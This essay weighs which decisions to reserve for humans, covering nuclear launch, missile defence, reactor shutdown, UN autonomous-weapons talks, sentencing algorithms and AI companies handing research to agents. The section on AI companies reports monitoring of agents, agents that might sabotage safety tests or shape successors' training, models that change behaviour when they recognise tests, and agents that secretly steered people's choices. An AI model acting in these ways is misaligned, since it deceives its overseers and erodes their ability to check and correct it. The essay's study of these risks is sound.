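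Suppose a government is considering a dam that would flood a valley. There is a 60% chance that the valley is ordinary, in which case the dam would bring a net benefit of $100 million. There is a 40% chance that the valley contains something irreplaceable, in which case the dam would do $80 million more harm than good. The expected value of building now is:

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = $28 million

This seems to favor building now, but waiting may be better if a survey will settle the question within a year. A government that waits can build if the valley turns out to be ordinary and leave it alone otherwise, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 = $60 million, minus the cost of the delay. Waiting is therefore better if the delay costs less than $32 million. This amount is the option value, the most that the government should pay to keep its choice open. It would be zero if no new information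 were coming, and much smaller if engineers could cheaply restore the valley later.

Li also cites the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who compare an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option. Acting uses up the option, so it is justified only if the expected gain is higher than usual. Li infers that AI systems built to maximise expected value will commit too early. That doesn't follow, because the dam calculation is itself an expected-value calculation, which a program can do as well as an economist can. A program will commit too early if its designers forget to include waiting among its choices or if it doesn't account for useful information that is still to come.

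During a missile warning, more useful information will nearly always arrive soon. A second type of sensor may confirm or contradict the first within minutes, and a country with submarines at sea can wait for it without losing its ability to retaliate.

### Which mistake is safer?

Deciding slowly keeps options open, but sometimes delay is the more dangerous choice. A reactor's protection system drives the control rods into the core within seconds if temperature, pressure or power goes outside its limits. This automatic shutdown errs on the side of safety, because after a false alarm the plant has only lost some electricity production and can start up again. An automatic nuclear launch does not, because nobody can call the missiles back if the alarm was false.

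Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *L* the harm from acting when it isn't, and *G* the harm from failing to act when it is. Acting is then the better choice if:

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

The figures here are invented. If a needless shutdown does 1 unit of harm and a missed one does 10,000, a reactor should shut down whenever the chance of real danger exceeds about 0.01%. A simple automatic rule suits this decision because the reactor should shut down at almost any sign of danger. Now suppose that a country could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, and that launching at a false alarm is 20 times worse than holding back during a real attack. Its leader should then launch only if the chance of a real attack exceeds about 95%. The alarm in the earlier warning system example had only about a 9% chance of being real, even after officers had accepted it.

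Engineers have to design systems so that supposedly safe actions, such as an emergency shutdown, are actually safe. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, but the graphite tips on the control rods briefly sped up the reaction and helped cause the explosion. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but three of them melted down because the tsunami had knocked out the power for cooling.

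For some decisions, neither option is safe. A judge who wrongly keeps a harmless person in prison does serious harm, and so does one who releases a person who then kills someone.

### Applying the tests

The table gives a rough answer to each question for six decisions, with a column for the safer mistake.

| Decision | Can anyone undo it? | Harm from a mistake | Feedback | Disputed values? | Public authority needed? | Time for a human | Safer mistake |
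| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear launch | No | Millions of deaths | Almost none | Yes | Yes | Minutes, more with submarines | Not launching |
| Missile interception | No | A missed missile, or a downed airliner | Tests and real attacks | A little | Yes, to set the rules | Often under a minute | Depends on the target |
| Conventional strike on people | No | From one death to hundreds | Often unreliable | Yes | Yes | Usually enough | Usually holding fire |
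| Reactor shutdown | Yes | Lost electricity, if needless | Tests and decades of operation | Hardly | Yes, to set the rules | Often seconds | Shutting down |
| Criminal sentence | Partly, on appeal | Years in prison, or a new crime | Partial | Yes | Yes | Days or weeks | None |
| Deploying an AI model or weakening its oversight | Sometimes | Unknown, possibly very large | Some, but models may behave differently in tests | Yes | Disputed | Usually days | Waiting |

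Nuclear launch and reactor shutdown give opposite results on almost every test. Lack of time is the only reason for using a machine that applies to both. Shutting down an overheating reactor can't wait, but a government can often get more time for the launch decision by protecting its weapons.

### Shooting down missiles

A ship's crew may have less than a minute to respond after a low-flying missile appears over the horizon, and a human who had to authorise every shot would often be too late. Navies therefore use guns such as the American Phalanx, which can detect, track and fire at a missile without further approval once the crew has put it in automatic mode.

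An automatic defensive gun wastes ammunition if it fires at nothing, but if it fires at an aircraft, people die, as they did when Patriot batteries shot down two allied planes in 2003. Engineers can reduce that risk by letting the system fire automatically only at objects that move in ways no crewed aircraft could, and commanders can restrict automatic mode to certain places and times. These limits probably protect an airliner better than an operator with ten seconds to press "cancel". Humans still decide whether to switch the system on, because that decision needs judgement.

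Defence against long-range nuclear missiles is a harder case, because people usually have time to take part in the decision and firing an interceptor may itself be risky. The United States keeps its long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, and one fired from Alaska might worry Russian radar operators. Still, intercepting a nuclear missile is far closer to shutting down a reactor than to launching a missile. A developer or government that bans "autonomous weapons" should say whether the ban covers missile defence, as the argument between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed.

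### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

In an attack on people, wrongly holding fire is usually safer than wrongly firing, and someone has to judge who may lawfully be killed. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said in November 2026 that machines can't understand the value of human life or assess context as humans can. According to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*, he called for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people.

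Most governments want rules of some kind on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) describes the first resolution on these weapons, which 164 states supported in the Assembly's disarmament committee. In 2025 the committee approved another resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations lists the six opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi.

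In 2026, 163 states voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 5 voted against and 9 abstained. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* dates the vote to 29 October, which suggests that it took place in committee. If so, support grew by seven votes in a year. The 2025 resolution had asked only for work on the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", as Stop Killer Robots complained in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The 2026 resolution called for negotiations, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, so its sponsors asked for more without losing support. Of the six states that opposed the 2025 resolution, only Burundi did not vote against the 2026 one. China abstained both times.

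These votes are not binding. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which states added a ban on blinding lasers in 1995, could write binding rules, but they work by consensus. In September 2026 they agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. In November they met in Geneva to decide what to do with it. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The parties promised further talks within two years and left open whether the result would be binding, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

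The mandate is for states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, as saying that Russia insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions". He thinks the states most committed to a treaty may negotiate one elsewhere if these talks fail. Supporters of the landmine ban did that in the 1990s and got their treaty without the United States or Russia.

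Blinding lasers were easier to ban because armies gave up little. Deen quotes Hegseth as saying that drones caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine. Humans still control most armed drones. Activists cited in Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) say that drones have struck targets independently in a few cases but not yet on a large scale. A ban would therefore still come fairly early, but it would cover a weapon that several armies badly want.

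The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict or control, and those designed or used to attack people directly. This is narrower than many campaigners' slogans suggest, and would leave room for missile defence. The rule also helps to judge drones that lose their radio link to jamming in the last seconds of flight. A human has decided on the attack if a pilot has already chosen a tank and the software only keeps the drone on course, but software that searches a village for fighters has to decide who is a fighter.

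### Sentencing

A judge has days or weeks to choose a sentence, so speed is no reason to automate sentencing. Some American courts use software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. But people disagree about what makes such an estimate fair, and better software doesn't end the disagreement.

A program can treat two groups of defendants equally by some measures and unequally by others. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, of whom 50 would reoffend in the first group and 20 in the second. The program flags some people in each group as high-risk. In both groups it finds 60% of the future offenders, and 60% of the people it flags would in fact reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in the first group, 20 of them wrongly, and 20 people in the second, 8 of them wrongly. A person who would not have reoffended has a 40% chance of being flagged in the first group (20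 out of 50) and a 10% chance in the second (8 out of 80).

When the groups reoffend at different rates, only a program that predicts perfectly can remove all of these inequalities. In 2016 ProPublica and the makers of COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, had roughly this argument, and each side could point to a reasonable measure of fairness. Legislators and judges should choose between the measures. They should also decide how much, if at all, a sentence should depend on future risk, since many people think it should mainly reflect what the defendant did.

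### Decisions inside AI companies

The companies that build AI are delegating more and more of that work to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety group Apollo Research, calls this "handoff". At Anthropic, AI agents led 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the agents did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the results. Anthropic's automated monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people review about 50.

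Humans still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. Apollo expects companies to come under pressure to delegate these too, because each human step slows down an otherwise automatic process. Anthropic has reported that around 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for human input. Apollo suggests that companies publish a list of decisions that only humans may authorise. The list could include approving a large training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of AI agents. Anthropic is considering such a requirement but hasn't said which decisions it would cover.

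Deployment is partly reversible. A company can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own computers, but not one that other people have downloaded. Weakening oversight belongs near the top of the list of decisions that should stay with humans, because it can also be hard to reverse. The company could restore the oversight, but it relies on that oversight to learn that it has made a mistake. An agent with goals that its developers didn't intend could also use the freedom to sabotage safety tests or influence the training of its successors.

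Apollo's examples also include shutting down AI agents or training runs, but stopping a system is usually less risky than letting it run, which suggests that humans needn't approve every shutdown in advance. The report describes an incident in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If the monitor had been able to stop the run itself, the company would have risked only a needless interruption. A faulty or badly motivated monitor might stop useful safety research, so humans should review each shutdown and decide when to restart the system.

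Requiring a human to approve a decision doesn't guarantee that the human actually makes it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents secretly promoted one option, and people chose it 86% of the time. They suggest that companies mix deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and measure how many the human decision-makers reject. American airport security already tests screeners in a similar way, by adding images of fictitious weapons to their X-ray displays. Armed forces could use the same method to test officers' trust in AI assessments, though the false alarm of 1979 is a reason to use equipment that isn't connected to the live warning system.

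### What do existing rules reserve for humans?

All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. The United States and Israel were not members at the time. The recommendation says that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems", and calls for a final human decision where the effects may be irreversible or hard to reverse. It isn't binding, and "as a rule" allows exceptions without saying what they are. Depending on how strictly it is read, it could rule out automatic missile defence or permit almost anything.

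The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding and specifies in more detail what human overseers must be able to do. Providers of high-risk systems, including some used in courts, policing, hiring and electricity supply, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. In most cases, two people must separately confirm an identification made by software that recognises people at a distance before anyone acts on it. This rule comes closer than the nuclear pledges to requiring an independent check. But the Act mostly requires human oversight of decisions rather than reserving them for humans, and it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. No European rule of this kind applies to any nuclear command system,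 including France's.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent people signed at its launch in September 2025, asks governments to agree on a few absolute prohibitions by the end of 2026. It suggests bans on delegating nuclear launch to AI, on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and on AI systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, but it leaves governments to choose and define the prohibitions. Governments will miss the deadline for autonomous weapons, since the Geneva talks on them are due to last until 2028.

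Engin and colleagues go furthest, proposing a "non-delegable core" of government decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or require moral judgement that nobody can spell out in advance. They argue that a human must take part in making these decisions, not just review the results afterwards. The better a system performs, they argue, the harder it is for the official supervising it to disagree, so improvement increases the pressure to delegate without making anyone more accountable. They also reject having one AI system check another, because this adds a step without adding a person who can answer for the decision.

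Their point about pressure is convincing and fits what Apollo describes. But the core is too large if meeting any one of the four criteria is enough. A gun that defends a warship exercises coercive power and has irreversible consequences, but requiring a human to take part in each shot would sometimes mean losing the ship. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundaries in each field to later work. The time test and the asymmetry of direction would help draw them.

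### Should the better decision-maker decide?

The main objection to all these rules is that they protect a principle at the expense of people. The argument runs as follows:

1. What matters most about a decision is what happens to the people it affects.
2. In some fields, AI makes fewer serious mistakes than humans do.
3. Requiring a human to approve or override the AI brings some of those mistakes back.
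4. Reserving such decisions for humans therefore costs lives, so whoever performs better should decide.

There is good evidence for the middle steps. Researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had about 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would be expected to have. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. Screening with the software found 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. On the third step, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and where AI was better, adding the human tended to make the results worse.

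A pedestrian killed by a drunk driver is no better off because a human was driving. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If automated driving could halve that number, every year of delay would mean around 20,000 avoidable deaths. Even Engin and colleagues accept that a government fails the public when it declines to use a system that would clearly improve people's lives. Supporters of a performance rule can add that it adjusts as AI improves, whereas a fixed list of decisions reserved for humans will soon be out of date.

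It seems right to let machines drive, because millions of trips provide feedback, nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better, and regulators can take a bad system off the road. Machines should also be able to shut down reactors without human approval. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically, but operators misread the water level and cut the flow, which helped to damage the core. Requiring human approval for close-range missile defence would also lead to deaths.

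In medicine, the job of looking for a tumour should go to whoever does it best, human or machine. The patient should still decide whether to have surgery, because her consent matters even if a machine could predict which choice she would regret less. Radiologists still read the scans in the Swedish trial, so it is not an example of replacing doctors.

The performance rule is partly right about criminal justice. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) used New York City data to simulate decisions about whom to hold in jail before trial. It estimated that an algorithm could cut the number of people jailed by up to 42% without increasing crime. Judges who ignore such predictions may therefore be keeping thousands of people in jail unnecessarily. But the researchers had to estimate part of this result, because courts can't observe what jailed defendants would have done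 if released. A sentence also has to reflect guilt, and outcome data can't show whether it does. A court could reasonably use the algorithm to recommend releases before trial and leave punishment to the judge.

For lethal strikes, the performance rule depends on the target. An army might show that software recognises radars or warships more reliably than its crews do. Showing this for people would be much harder, because armies often don't know whom they killed and have a motive to count the dead as fighters. The rule requires someone independent to measure performance, and in war there often isn't anyone. Nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, no findings had been published.

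AI companies can measure how well agents do research, but those measurements are less useful for deciding whether to trust agents with their own oversight. Pistillo and colleagues report that models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and changing their behaviour. An agent with a good record may therefore be trustworthy, or it may only have known about the test. Until researchers can tell the difference, an agent shouldn't approve its own release, though it may well be the best available reviewer of its own code.

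We have no evidence comparing how well humans and AI systems make nuclear launch decisions, so the rule can't yet determine who should make them. Option value is still a reason to keep the decision with humans, since a government could automate it later if convincing evidence appears. If it automates now, it might have to discover its mistake through a war. Waiting is also risky because human leaders can start a nuclear war by mistake, but giving them more time and requiring a second person's consent would reduce that risk without automation.
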